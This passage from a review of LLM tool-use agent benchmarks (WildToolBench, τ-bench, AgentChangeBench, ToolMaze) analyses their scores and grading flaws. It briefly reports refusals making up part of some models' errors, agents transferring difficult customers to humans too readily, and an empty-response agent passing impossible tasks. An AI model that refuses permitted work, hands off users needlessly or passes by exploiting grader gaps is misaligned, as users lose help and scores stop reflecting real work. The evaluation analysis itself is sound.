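An average can also hide a specific weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked fourth with ideal users but twelfth with users who mentioned options that don't exist, and its score fell from 41.9% to 19.7%. MiniMax-M2.5 fell only from 32.9% to 29.1% and overtook it. Part of this reversal may be luck, since it is one of the largest in the results, but the gap between the two models with these users is 22 tasks out of 234. This weakness would matter to a company whose customers often ask for things it doesn't offer.

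### WildToolBench and its user logs

RUT-Bench starts with a clean request and makes it messier. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present WildToolBench, a set of 256 conversations with four tasks each, which they wrote to imitate habits they had seen in user logs.

Yu and colleagues identified common patterns in the logs and put samples of real messages into prompts as examples. Language models then wrote new scenarios and user messages for the conversations. Human experts chose the best candidates, edited them and corrected the reference tool calls. Nine people spent a month on this work. They rated 62% of the data as sound in the first round of review and 100% after four rounds.

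The main fault was that the generated users were too well organised. After asking about today's weather in Beijing, one asked, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The experts shortened this to "How about Shanghai?" RUT-Bench had no comparable human editing, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its generated messages may miss the way people really talk. *TraceDance* (2026) instead builds tests from records of agents already in use.

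Yu and colleagues say that their scenarios follow the same distribution as the logs, but the mix of tasks clearly doesn't. They divided the tasks equally among four types: those that need one tool call, those that need several, those where the agent should ask for a missing detail, and those where it should answer without a tool. Users' requests are very unlikely to split so evenly. The design ensures that the benchmark tests each skill often enough, but it also means that a score of 60% doesn't predict success with 60% of real requests.

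### Combined requests, hidden details and changes of task type

Yu and colleagues built the conversations around three user habits. In the first, users combine several simple requests in one message, such as finding popular films and making a slide for a survey. Some steps depend on others and some can run at the same time, so there may be many correct solutions. Experts mark which calls depend on which, and a program lists every permitted order.

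Suppose the agent has to search, examine the search results and make a slide that needs neither of the other steps. There are five permitted orders:

- search, examine, slide
- search, slide, examine
- slide, search, examine
- search and slide together, then examine
- search, then examine and slide together

The grader checks each of the agent's calls in turn against this list, and the attempt ends if a call fits none of the remaining orders. An agent that completes any of the five orders solves the task. It also earns credit for an optimal path if it completes one of the last two, which take two rounds of calls instead of three. A separate progress score gives partial credit for correct calls in an unfinished attempt.

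The second habit is leaving out what the conversation has already established. In an example from the code released with *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, a user asks for five anime wallpapers and then asks, "Who is the uploader of the third wallpaper?" The agent has to find the third wallpaper's ID in its earlier answer and use it in the next call. The agent already has the detail and the first request is finished, so this is neither gradual disclosure nor a goal change.

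Yu and colleagues count the third habit, "instruction transition", whenever consecutive tasks belong to different types, for example when a user chats for a moment after a task that needed a tool. Moving from Beijing's weather to Shanghai's does not count, because each question needs one tool call. The definition therefore depends on the kind of response the agent should give, and a transition need not make anything the user said earlier out of date, even though the term suggests a change of goal.

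According to Yu and colleagues, 15.7% of the tasks in the third version of BFCL, which uses scripted conversations, depend on information hidden in the conversation, and 39.7% involve a transition. Both features occur throughout WildToolBench.

### Scores for 57 models

No model got all four tasks right in more than 15% of the conversations. The table shows five of the 57 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

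| Model | One call | Several calls | Ask for a detail | No tool needed | All tasks | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6% | 40.2% | 52.3% | 94.9% | 61.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 80.5% | 56.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 41.8% | 39.5% | 78.1% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 57.8% | 40.6% | 44.5% | 81.3% | 56.1% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 84.4% | 49.1% | 5.9% |

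The 15% is low largely because a model must get all four tasks right. A model that had a 61% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, would complete about 14% of the conversations (0.61⁴), close to the 14.5% that Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed.

Perhaps the most useful result from WildToolBench is that most models often called a tool when the correct response was to ask a clarifying question. This suggests that models of that generation asked too few questions, whereas RUT-Bench probably penalises some sensible ones. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks tested different models and the right response depends on whether the agent could have found the answer itself.

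Models also did worse later in the conversation. Gemini 2.0 Thinking solved 78.1% of the first tasks and 50.4% of the fourth. But only later tasks can depend on details from earlier ones, so the drop may not be due to length alone. Among the hidden-detail tasks, those that depended on details from more than two turns back were the hardest, and no model reached 50% on them.

Accuracy fell by up to 30% as the number of transitions increased. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model tends to repeat its previous kind of response, so after calling a tool it calls another when it should only talk. They also note that the tasks with frequent transitions are harder in themselves. The mix of task types may differ too, which matters because Gemini 2.0 Thinking solves 95% of one type and 40% of another. The size of the effect of transitions remains unknown without a comparison of the same task in conversations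 with fewer of them.

### Comparing WildToolBench with older benchmarks

Yu and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks overstate progress in tool use. As evidence, they compare the same models' scores on WildToolBench and older benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 54.8% on the third version of BFCL and 12.5% on WildToolBench. This comparison can't establish their claim, because the tasks, the tools and the grader all changed along with the users' behaviour. WildToolBench has no version of its tasks without the messy behaviour, so it can't show how much that behaviour lowers scores. RUT-Bench can, although its silent user makes the result harder to interpret.

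The same scores give only limited support to the ranking claim because most of them, like those from IntentFlux, are too close to establish an order. Across the ten models that Yu and colleagues compare, the rank correlation between WildToolBench and BFCL is only about 0.2 for BFCL's third version and 0.1 for its fourth. But nine of the ten models completed between 9% and 14% of the WildToolBench conversations, and with 256 conversations the difference between two such models has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

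GPT-5 is the exception, ranking second of the ten models on BFCL's fourth version but last on WildToolBench, where it completed 5.9% of the conversations, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but the users' behaviour may not be the cause. Yu and colleagues class 31.7% of GPT-5's errors as redundant calls, the highest share among the leading models. WildToolBench's path matching can fail an agent for an extra lookup, while BFCL's multi-turn checker does not penalise extra calls that leave the state correct, so the difference in grading could explain part of the reversal.

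WildToolBench's detailed scores support the diagnosis claim more strongly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 each solved 39.1% of the tasks that need several calls. But o1 took an optimal path in 39.8% of the tasks where calls could run at the same time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in none, apparently because it made its calls one after another. The two would get the same pass-or-fail grade, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet would keep the user waiting longer. The types of errors also varied between models. Refusals made up 24.6% of Gemini 2.0 Thinking's errors and 3.7% of Grok 4's, while choosing the wrong tool or missing information accounted for 8.0% of Gemini 2.0 Thinking's and 24.1% of Grok 4's.

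As the critics say, a single success rate hides these differences. But WildToolBench, itself a static benchmark, revealed them using conversations and reference calls that people had written and checked in advance.

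## Tests with a simulated customer whose goals change

WildToolBench sends its messages in a fixed order whatever the agent does, whereas a simulated user can react when the agent asks a needless question or pursues the wrong request. The best-known test with a simulated user is τ-bench ("tau bench"), which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released in June 2024. AgentChangeBench, which Rana and colleagues built to test how agents handle changing goals, reuses tasks and software from τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, so faults in the τ-bench family can affect its results too.

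### How τ-bench runs and grades a conversation

Each τ-bench task has four parts:

- A simulated user follows a written instruction that the agent never sees. It says who the customer is, what they want and what they know.
- A policy sets out the company's rules, such as when a customer may cancel a flight.
- A database holds the company's records. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, count 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders in the retail version.
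- Tools let the agent use the database. In retail, six tools read records and seven change them.

The agent and the simulated customer talk until the customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the correct final state, and in some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. The agent passes only if everything matches. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

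The lamp episode would fit this format fairly well. The hidden instruction could tell the customer to ask for a return and then switch to an exchange. Unlike BFCL's scripted user, this customer could reply if the agent asked for confirmation before filing anything.

A customer's request in τ-bench can depend on what the agent finds, so Rana and colleagues are not quite right to call the benchmark's goals static. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe an airline task in which a traveller wants to change a flight, but will book a new basic economy ticket if the change costs too much. The request depends on the price, much as the Magentic-UI users' orders depended on the menu. But both requests and the correct result were fixed when the task was written, and τ-bench doesn't score such changes separately.

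### Consistency over repeated runs

The simulated user words its messages differently each time, so an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure this. Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, and let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The estimates are:

- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

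With 6 successes in 8 runs, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes. pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 0.21. pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures, any four runs must include a success. The benchmark averages these values over all tasks. (Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but with few runs that shortcut is too generous on average.)

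In τ-bench's first results, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail runs, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is weak or that it is inconsistent. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard scores consistency separately in *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. One agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for consistency, while another with 72.3% accuracy scores 0.58. The first agent fails more often, but it tends to fail the same tasks each time.

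### When the customer has tools too

In τ-bench the customer can only talk, but in technical support the customer often has to do something. For τ²-bench's telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues therefore gave the simulated customer a simulated phone with 30 tools, 15 for reading its state and 15 for changing it. The agent can switch on roaming in the company's system, but it has to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode.

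A program creates these tasks by combining faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, a function that repairs it and a check that the service works again. Faults from 15 groups combine into 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues use 114. The grade depends only on the final checks, so the agent may repair the service in any way.

Barres and colleagues also ran the same tasks without a customer, giving the agent a ticket describing the problem and control of all the tools. Adding the customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points. Because the customer wants a working phone throughout, the drop reflects the difficulty of working through another person, not of adapting to a new goal.

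The simulated customers also made mistakes. Two reviewers read each of 200 conversations and found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most errors were harmless, but they made the task impossible to complete in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

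Such errors lower pass^k more than a single-run score. If they occurred at random in 13% of airline runs, a perfect agent would succeed in 87% of runs but have a pass^4 of 57% (0.87⁴). The errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make the drop in pass^4 smaller.

### Faulty answers and an agent that does nothing

Wrong grades can also come from how the tasks are scored. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that ignores the customer passes them.

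This flaw could be especially serious in a test of withdrawn goals. If a customer asks for a return and then withdraws the request, the correct result is again an unchanged database. An agent that understood the withdrawal would get the same grade as one that never understood the return. A fair test would also require the agent to complete another task in the same conversation.

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and found that many reference answers were wrong. In one retail task, the reference answer exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. In an airline task, the reference answer issued a $150 certificate for a delay. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the flight, and this customer wanted neither. By their estimate, such errors limited scores to about 70% in airline and 92% in retail.

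The simulated users' instructions were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might offer to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, only one of which the benchmark accepted. A good agent would ask which card to use, but the simulated customer couldn't know because the instruction didn't specify which one.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions.

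| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks. The original order meant little, because GPT-5 trailed by 6 points, or three tasks out of 50. It then led Qwen3 by just over 20 points, so the faulty tasks had hidden a large difference between the models. Part of each gain may come from clearer instructions, which make the conversations easier, rather than from better answers.

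GPT-5's gain of 33.6 points is larger than the 15 to 22 points that models lost when goals changed in Tack and colleagues' maths test. A difference between an old τ-bench score and a score on a newer test could therefore be due more to faulty tasks than to changing goals.

Other groups have also made corrections. Princeton HAL reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page and offers the other 26 as a clean set. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announces a third version, with fixes that came largely from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, where Cuadron and colleagues work. The software's own page, Sierra's *τ-Bench*, reports more than 75 fixes. Barres dates the release to March 18, 2026, so scores from before and after that date may refer to different tasks with the same name.

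### Scores in 2026

Strong models now solve nearly all of the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, while the best of the four models that Barres and colleagues tested in 2025 solved about 50%. Guiding a simulated customer through a repair is evidently no longer a serious obstacle for the leading models, and their scores are so close that the test can hardly distinguish them.

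OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* ranked Claude Fable 5 first on the airline tasks on October 22, 2026, with 80.2%. That is above the 70% limit that Cuadron and colleagues estimated for the original tasks, which suggests that OpenRouter uses corrected ones. OpenRouter runs the test mainly to compare the companies that host the models, because the same model can score differently depending on where it runs. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first on the retail tasks in August 2026, with 91.9%, which was about the highest score possible if those were the original tasks.

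The banking tasks in τ³-bench are much harder. The agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents, some of which mention tools that are not in its tool list. Sierra reports that GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the tasks, and that the success rate reached only about 40% even when the agent was given the right documents. Later models have improved on this. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, at 38.1% on banking and 94.7% on telecom.

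Sierra also tested voice agents with callers who interrupt. Three voice systems succeeded in 31–51% of cases with clean audio and no interruptions, and in 26–38% with realistic audio and turn-taking. Background noise and poor phone lines also contributed to the drop, so these results don't isolate the effect of interruptions.

None of these scores isolates the effect of a change in the customer's goals, which is what AgentChangeBench was meant to measure.

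### AgentChangeBench's tasks and customers

AgentChangeBench has 315 tasks: 50 in banking, 100 in airline and 165 in retail. Rana and colleagues adapted about half of them from τ²-bench and wrote the rest with the help of a language model. (The benchmark's abstract mentions 2,835 "task sequences", which is the number of runs when three models attempt each task three times.)

Most tasks specify an ordered list of goals, such as authentication, then transactions, then a dispute. The agent never sees this list. The simulated customer moves to the next goal after four messages on the current one, after a helpful step by the agent, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. The agent can therefore affect when the customer moves on, but not what they ask for next.

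Rana and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts follow a schedule and that the customer often announces them. A more basic problem is that many of the shifts just move on to the customer's next task. A customer who has unlocked a card and now wants to dispute a charge hasn't made any earlier instruction outdated. Authentication isn't even something the customer wants for its own sake. An agent can handle such a sequence well without ever abandoning a goal, whereas it has to abandon one when the lamp customer switches from a return to an exchange.

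The simulated customers have five personas, with labels such as EASY_1 and HARD_1. Average success ranged from 43% with HARD_1 to 58% with MEDIUM_2, but it is hard to tell which traits explain the difference because Rana and colleagues describe some personas in two incompatible ways. HARD_1 is suspicious and demands proof in one description, but is nervous and apologetic in the other. EASY_2 is easily distracted in one and a careful parent who double-checks everything in the other.

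### The four measures

Success is a weighted average with partial credit:

success = 0.25 × information + 0.45 × actions + 0.30 × behaviour

"Actions" is the score for the tool calls the task requires, and "behaviour" is the share of statements about good conduct that a judge model accepts as true. Rana and colleagues define "information" in two ways, as a judge's rating of how clear and helpful the agent was and as a check that the agent stated certain values. Their sample task fits the second definition.

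Tool efficiency depends on *T*, the share of calls that run without an error, and *P*, the share whose arguments fit the schema:

efficiency = 0.6*T* + 0.4*P*

Every combination of model and task set in the main experiment scored between 95% and 100%, so the measure barely separates them. It also can't detect the error that matters most after a goal change, because a call that serves an abandoned goal can still run perfectly.

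Redundancy is the share of calls that exactly repeat another call within three turns or exceed two calls to the same function in a batch. τ-bench hardly penalises redundant calls. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of calls in each run with the number in the reference solution. For GPT-5 in retail, each extra or missing call that changes records multiplied the odds of success by 0.35, while each extra or missing lookup multiplied them by 0.99, which is indistinguishable from no effect. We would expect this when the grade depends on the final database.

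The fourth measure, recovery time, is the count of turns described earlier. Rana and colleagues put more emphasis on the recovery *rate*, the share of shifts that the agent acknowledges without transferring the customer to a human. A shift can count toward this rate even if the agent makes no relevant tool call and gets no result.

### A blocked card and a disputed charge

Rana and colleagues reproduce one run in which GPT-4o serves an impatient business customer. The task's goals are to unlock a card and then dispute a charge of $149.99.

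In the first message, the customer asks the agent to unlock a card and dispute a charge. The agent verifies the customer's identity, lists the two actions and gets a "yes". It unlocks the card, but the call to file the dispute returns an error, perhaps because someone has already disputed the charge. The agent explains this and offers to transfer the customer to a human. Before answering, the customer asks about limits on wire transfers. The agent can't look these up, so it transfers the customer.

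An all-or-nothing grade would fail this run, since the agent missed some requirements. Rana and colleagues don't give its score, but the task's criteria allow an estimate:

- **Actions:** the task requires the agent to verify the customer and unlock the card. It did both, for a score of 1.
- **Information:** the agent had to state the amount, the transaction number and the account number. It never gave the customer the account number, so it scores 2/3.
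- **Behaviour:** a judge could reasonably accept two of the four statements, that the agent verified the customer first and guided them through the dispute. It didn't explain how long unlocking would take, and it did transfer the customer. That gives 1/2.

The total is 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 1/2, or about 0.77. A developer can learn more from this score than from a fail, because the agent completed half of the job and the breakdown shows where it fell short.

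The 0.77 also overstates how well the agent did, because filing the dispute isn't a required action. The agent gets full marks for actions even though the customer's second request ended in an error. The run is also a poor example of a goal shift, since the customer stated both planned goals at the start. The only unexpected request was the question about wire transfers, which isn't on the task's list.

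The recovery rule errs in the opposite direction. Because of the later transfer, it would count any shift in this conversation as unrecovered, even though the agent tried to file the dispute as soon as it had unlocked the card.

### Whether the results support the conclusions

The main experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the average success score and the recovery rate for each. "Adapted" tasks come from τ²-bench.

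| Tasks | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: recovery | Claude: success | Claude: recovery | Gemini: success | Gemini: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, adapted | 64.8% | 91.6% | 60.4% | 90.7% | 54.0% | 32.1% |
| Airline, new | 59.5% | 92.2% | 69.9% | 79.2% | 40.7% | not given |
| Retail, adapted | 62.3% | 91.9% | 79.6% | 89.5% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Retail, new | 50.7% | 88.0% | 61.6% | 91.8% | 51.3% | 53.5% |
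| Banking, new | 51.3% | 79.3% | 57.5% | 58.5% | 27.9% | 57.7% |

Rana and colleagues conclude that the new tasks with goal shifts are harder and that high accuracy "does not imply robustness under dynamic goals". To support this, they would need to compare the same tasks with and without shifts. But they added goal sequences to the adapted tasks too, so those aren't a baseline without shifts. The judge counted more shifts in GPT-4o's adapted airline runs (179) than in its new ones (90). The new tasks also aren't versions of the adapted ones. Claude did 9.5 points better on the new airline tasks than on the adapted ones.

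In retail, the lower scores on new tasks come mostly from the information component, where Claude fell from 79.1% to 14.7%, GPT-4o from 58.0% to 11.4%, and Gemini from 66.1% to 14.4%. Their action scores fell by at most about 5 points, and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Three quite different models failed to state the required values but still took most of the right actions, so the cause is probably how the new tasks specify those values. Rana and colleagues instead attribute GPT-4o's low score to too many requests for confirmation.

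A bigger flaw is that the recovery rate mostly shows how seldom agents transferred the customer, because they almost always acknowledged the new request. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o had a recovery rate of 92.2% and transferred the customer after 7.8% of the shifts, which adds up to exactly 100%. The two percentages add up to at least 98.5% in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task set that have a recovery rate. A company might want to know how often agents transfer customers, but a transfer can be the right decision, and an agent can stay in the conversation without adapting. It can also acknowledge a request and then get it wrong, which is how GPT-4o could have a success score of 59.5% on the same airline tasks.

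The contrast that Rana and colleagues stress most, between GPT-4o's 92.2% and Gemini's 48.6% on new airline tasks, has a further problem. Gemini's figure is missing from the full results, where they explain that they lacked the credits to assess its recovery. Other figures disagree as well:

- The main text gives Claude 79.57% on new retail tasks, but in the full results that is its score on the adapted ones. It scored 61.58% on the new ones.
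- Gemini's banking score is 47.36% in one table and 27.85% in another.
- GPT-4o's component scores on adapted airline tasks produce a success score of 54.5% under the formula, not the published 64.84%.

The last discrepancy could affect the ranking claim. In the published scores, GPT-4o leads Claude on the adapted airline tasks, and Claude leads on the new ones. Applying the formula to the component scores puts Claude ahead on both, with 55.5% on the adapted tasks. Some adapted tasks may lack one of the components, which would explain the mismatch, but the change in ranking is too uncertain to count as evidence. In retail, the three models rank in the same order on both sets.

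The redundancy scores are also hard to believe. The measure flags 591 of GPT-4o's 663 calls on the new retail tasks, or 89%, as redundant. If the total covers all three runs of about 50 tasks, GPT-4o made only about one non-redundant call for every two runs. Looking up a customer and changing an order takes more calls than that, yet GPT-4o earned 63% of the credit for actions, so the measure must flag many necessary calls. For instance, looking up three different orders may exceed the limit of two calls to one function. Reading an order again after a goal change can also be wise, because its status may have changed.

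The partial scores are AgentChangeBench's most useful contribution. Rana and colleagues report that pass^k often fell to zero on the new tasks while success scores stayed between 40% and 60%. When every model gets a zero, a developer can't tell what went wrong, whereas the component scores at least show whether the agent missed an action or failed to report a value. This supports the diagnosis claim, although the benefit comes from finer grading rather than from the goal shifts, and a static test could use the same formula.

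### Customers who digress, lose patience or leave things out

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* offers a better-controlled comparison, though it tests difficult behaviour rather than changes of goal. The study ran each of 157 τ-bench tasks four times with a cooperative customer and four times with each of four difficult ones. One asked for services the agent couldn't provide, another chatted about unrelated matters, a third grew angry at delays and the fourth sent very short or unfinished messages. Each task's correct final database was the same for all five customers.

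| Model | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Unrelated chat | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

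Unrelated chat reduced the models' successes the most, by an average of 29.1% over these tasks and a second set of 89 booking tasks. In RUT-Bench, unrelated side goals had the smallest effect, reducing the proprietary models' successes by 8.4%. The simulated customer's reactions probably explain much of this difference. RUT-Bench's scripted user doesn't react if the agent ignores a remark, but the simulated customer complains, and the agent has to finish within 30 steps. GPT-4.1-nano ignored the most remarks, drew the most complaints and often ran out of steps.

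The pattern is reversed for incomplete messages, which made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini on τ-bench, while the proprietary models in RUT-Bench lost 45.2% of their successes when details were missing. The two tests use different models and leave out different information, but the contrast fits the suspicion that RUT-Bench's losses come partly from a customer who can't answer questions.

Difficult behaviours can also lower scores more together than alone. Impatience and incomplete messages each left GPT-4.1-mini's score almost unchanged, but together they lowered it from 45.5% to 38.1%. An impatient customer who also chatted lowered it to 33.8%.

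The agent's score also depends on how the researchers build the simulated customer. When they just told a model to behave in these ways, the agent's score on the booking tasks usually fell less than it did with their more elaborate simulator. With a customer who both chatted and sent incomplete messages, for example, the agent scored 87.6%, against 76.1% with the elaborate simulator. People who compared the two preferred the elaborate version about 70% of the time, so it is the more realistic of the two, but this doesn't show that it matches real customers.

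The researchers also left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the correct solution is to transfer the customer to a human. Agents transferred difficult customers so readily that they would have passed those tasks for the wrong reason. AgentChangeBench's recovery rate has the reverse problem because it counts every transfer as a failure.

The five models ranked in the same order for all five kinds of customer, on both τ-bench and the booking tasks. The models differ widely in ability, which makes a stable order more likely, but the result still counts against the ranking claim for this kind of difficulty.

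The evidence for the level claim is stronger, especially for a model trained only on cooperative customers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on successful booking conversations with such customers. It then succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers, but with only 73.0% of those who sent incomplete messages and 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised success to 78.4% for incomplete messages and 85.7% for unavailable services, and slightly, to 93.5%, for cooperative customers.

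## Experiments that change tool outputs, interfaces and surroundings

In most of the tests so far, the tools worked. The lamp customer's agent also had to handle a failed lookup, and live tools can time out, change their interface or return wrong data. A changed tool poses a similar problem to a changed goal, since in both cases the agent has to notice that something it relied on no longer holds and revise its plan. If one skill covered both, researchers could learn how agents cope with changing user goals from tests with faulty tools, which are easier to grade because the user's goal stays fixed.

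### Four ways for one lookup to fail

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, present ToolMaze, a benchmark that sorts tool faults in two ways. A fault is announced if the tool returns an error message, and silent if it returns a normal-looking answer that is wrong. It is temporary if the next call works, and permanent if the tool never recovers. Suppose the agent looks up the lamp order by email address. The lookup could fail in four ways:

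| Fault | What the lookup returns | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, temporary | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Make the same call again |
| Announced, permanent | "Tool Permanently Removed" | Search by name and postcode instead, or stop and tell the customer if there is no other way |
| Silent, temporary | An order delivered before the customer placed it | Notice the contradiction and make the same call again |
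| Silent, permanent | The same impossible dates every time | Notice, then search another way or stop |

An agent that spots a silent fault can't know whether it is temporary until it calls the tool again.

ToolMaze has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four kinds of fault. In 300 of the tasks, the agent can do some part of the work in more than one way. The fault affects only the first of the interchangeable tools that the agent tries, so a working route always remains. The other 100 tasks have only one route. To pass one of these under a permanent fault, the agent must stop and report the problem.

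A language model wrote the silent errors, with instructions to make them detectable by common sense. Examples include a price of −$50 and the weather in Tokyo in answer to a question about Beijing. In one published case, a tool that converts dates and times keeps returning corrupt data and the agent has no alternative. Two models recognise the corruption, but one stops and the other continues to the next step.

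### A warning in the prompt

Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested nine models with an ordinary prompt and again with one that warns of tool failures and explains how to respond. The table gives success rates for five of them. Where a cell has two figures, the second is the rate with the warning prompt.

| Model | No fault | Announced, temporary | Announced, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
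|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0 → 75.5% | 27.0 → 39.5% | 5.8 → 27.8% | 6.0 → 25.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0 → 66.3% | 32.5 → 37.0% | 8.0 → 14.8% | 8.5 → 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8 → 65.3% | 30.0 → 42.5% | 6.8 → 43.3% | 9.0 → 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 68.0 → 71.3% | 34.8 → 46.8% | 12.0 → 25.5% | 9.8 → 19.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5 → 44.3% | 22.8 → 25.3% | 9.5 → 9.3% | 7.3 → 9.0% |

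Silent faults lowered pass rates by far the most. With the ordinary prompt, none of these models passed more than 12% of the tasks with a silent fault, though all of them passed more than half without one.

The ordinary prompt partly explains the low scores. It instructs the agent to complete every sub-task and doesn't mention stopping, so an agent that kept going was arguably following its instructions. But stopping is the only way to pass the single-route tasks under a permanent fault. When the tool reported such a fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9% of these tasks with the ordinary prompt and 60% with the prompt that allowed it to stop.

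The warning also affects how the models compare. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 77.0% and GPT-5.5 had 70.0%. Averaged over the four kinds of fault, Claude scored 21.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with the ordinary prompt, compared with 42.0% and 43.6% with the warning. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between success without faults and success with them is 0.65 with the ordinary prompt and 0.77 with the warning. ToolMaze therefore gives some support to the ranking claim for faulty tools, although a warning of a few lines removed most of Claude's disadvantage.

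### Faults in BFCL conversations

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) added faults to 24 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Each faulty run had one fault, in which a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20–60% or a list with an item missing. Six models made 1,920 runs, of which 1,694 were usable because the planned fault occurred or none was planned.

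Agents' results vary even without faults, so Kraishan also compared pairs of fault-free runs of the same model on the same task. The two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The table shows this rate alongside how often a run with a fault ended in the same state as a fault-free one.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
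| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents were much more likely to react to an error message than to a wrong value, but only a missing tool clearly changed the final outcome. That result is hard to interpret because Kraishan writes both that later calls behave normally after a fault and that no retry can undo a missing tool. If the tool stays missing, some tasks may be impossible, because Kraishan removed a tool that the reference solution uses.

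The other three faults had little effect on the final state, which counts against the level claim for brief faults. But the measure ignores what the agent tells the user. If an agent reads a false fuel level and passes it on, the user is misinformed even though the final state is correct. Kraishan also notes that with a single clean run as the baseline, three of the four faults would have looked harmful, although their effects were within ordinary variation.

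We also shouldn't expect agents to notice every wrong value. An agent can detect a fuel level that exceeds the size of the tank, but it can't detect that a list is missing an item unless it has seen the full list before. ToolMaze's silent errors were meant to be obvious, but some of these wrong values may be impossible to detect.

Three of the six models were reasoning versions of the other three. The reasoning versions treated results as problems less often (by 9.3 points), changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points) and recovered about equally often. Kraishan takes this to mean that reasoning models notice less. But the same pattern could appear if they noticed faults and changed their plans without mentioning them, because that counts as not noticing.

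Kraishan also told two of the models to check each result briefly, which made no measurable difference. ToolMaze's warning may have worked better because it describes what usable data look like and what to do when they are unusable.

### Faults at each stage of a call

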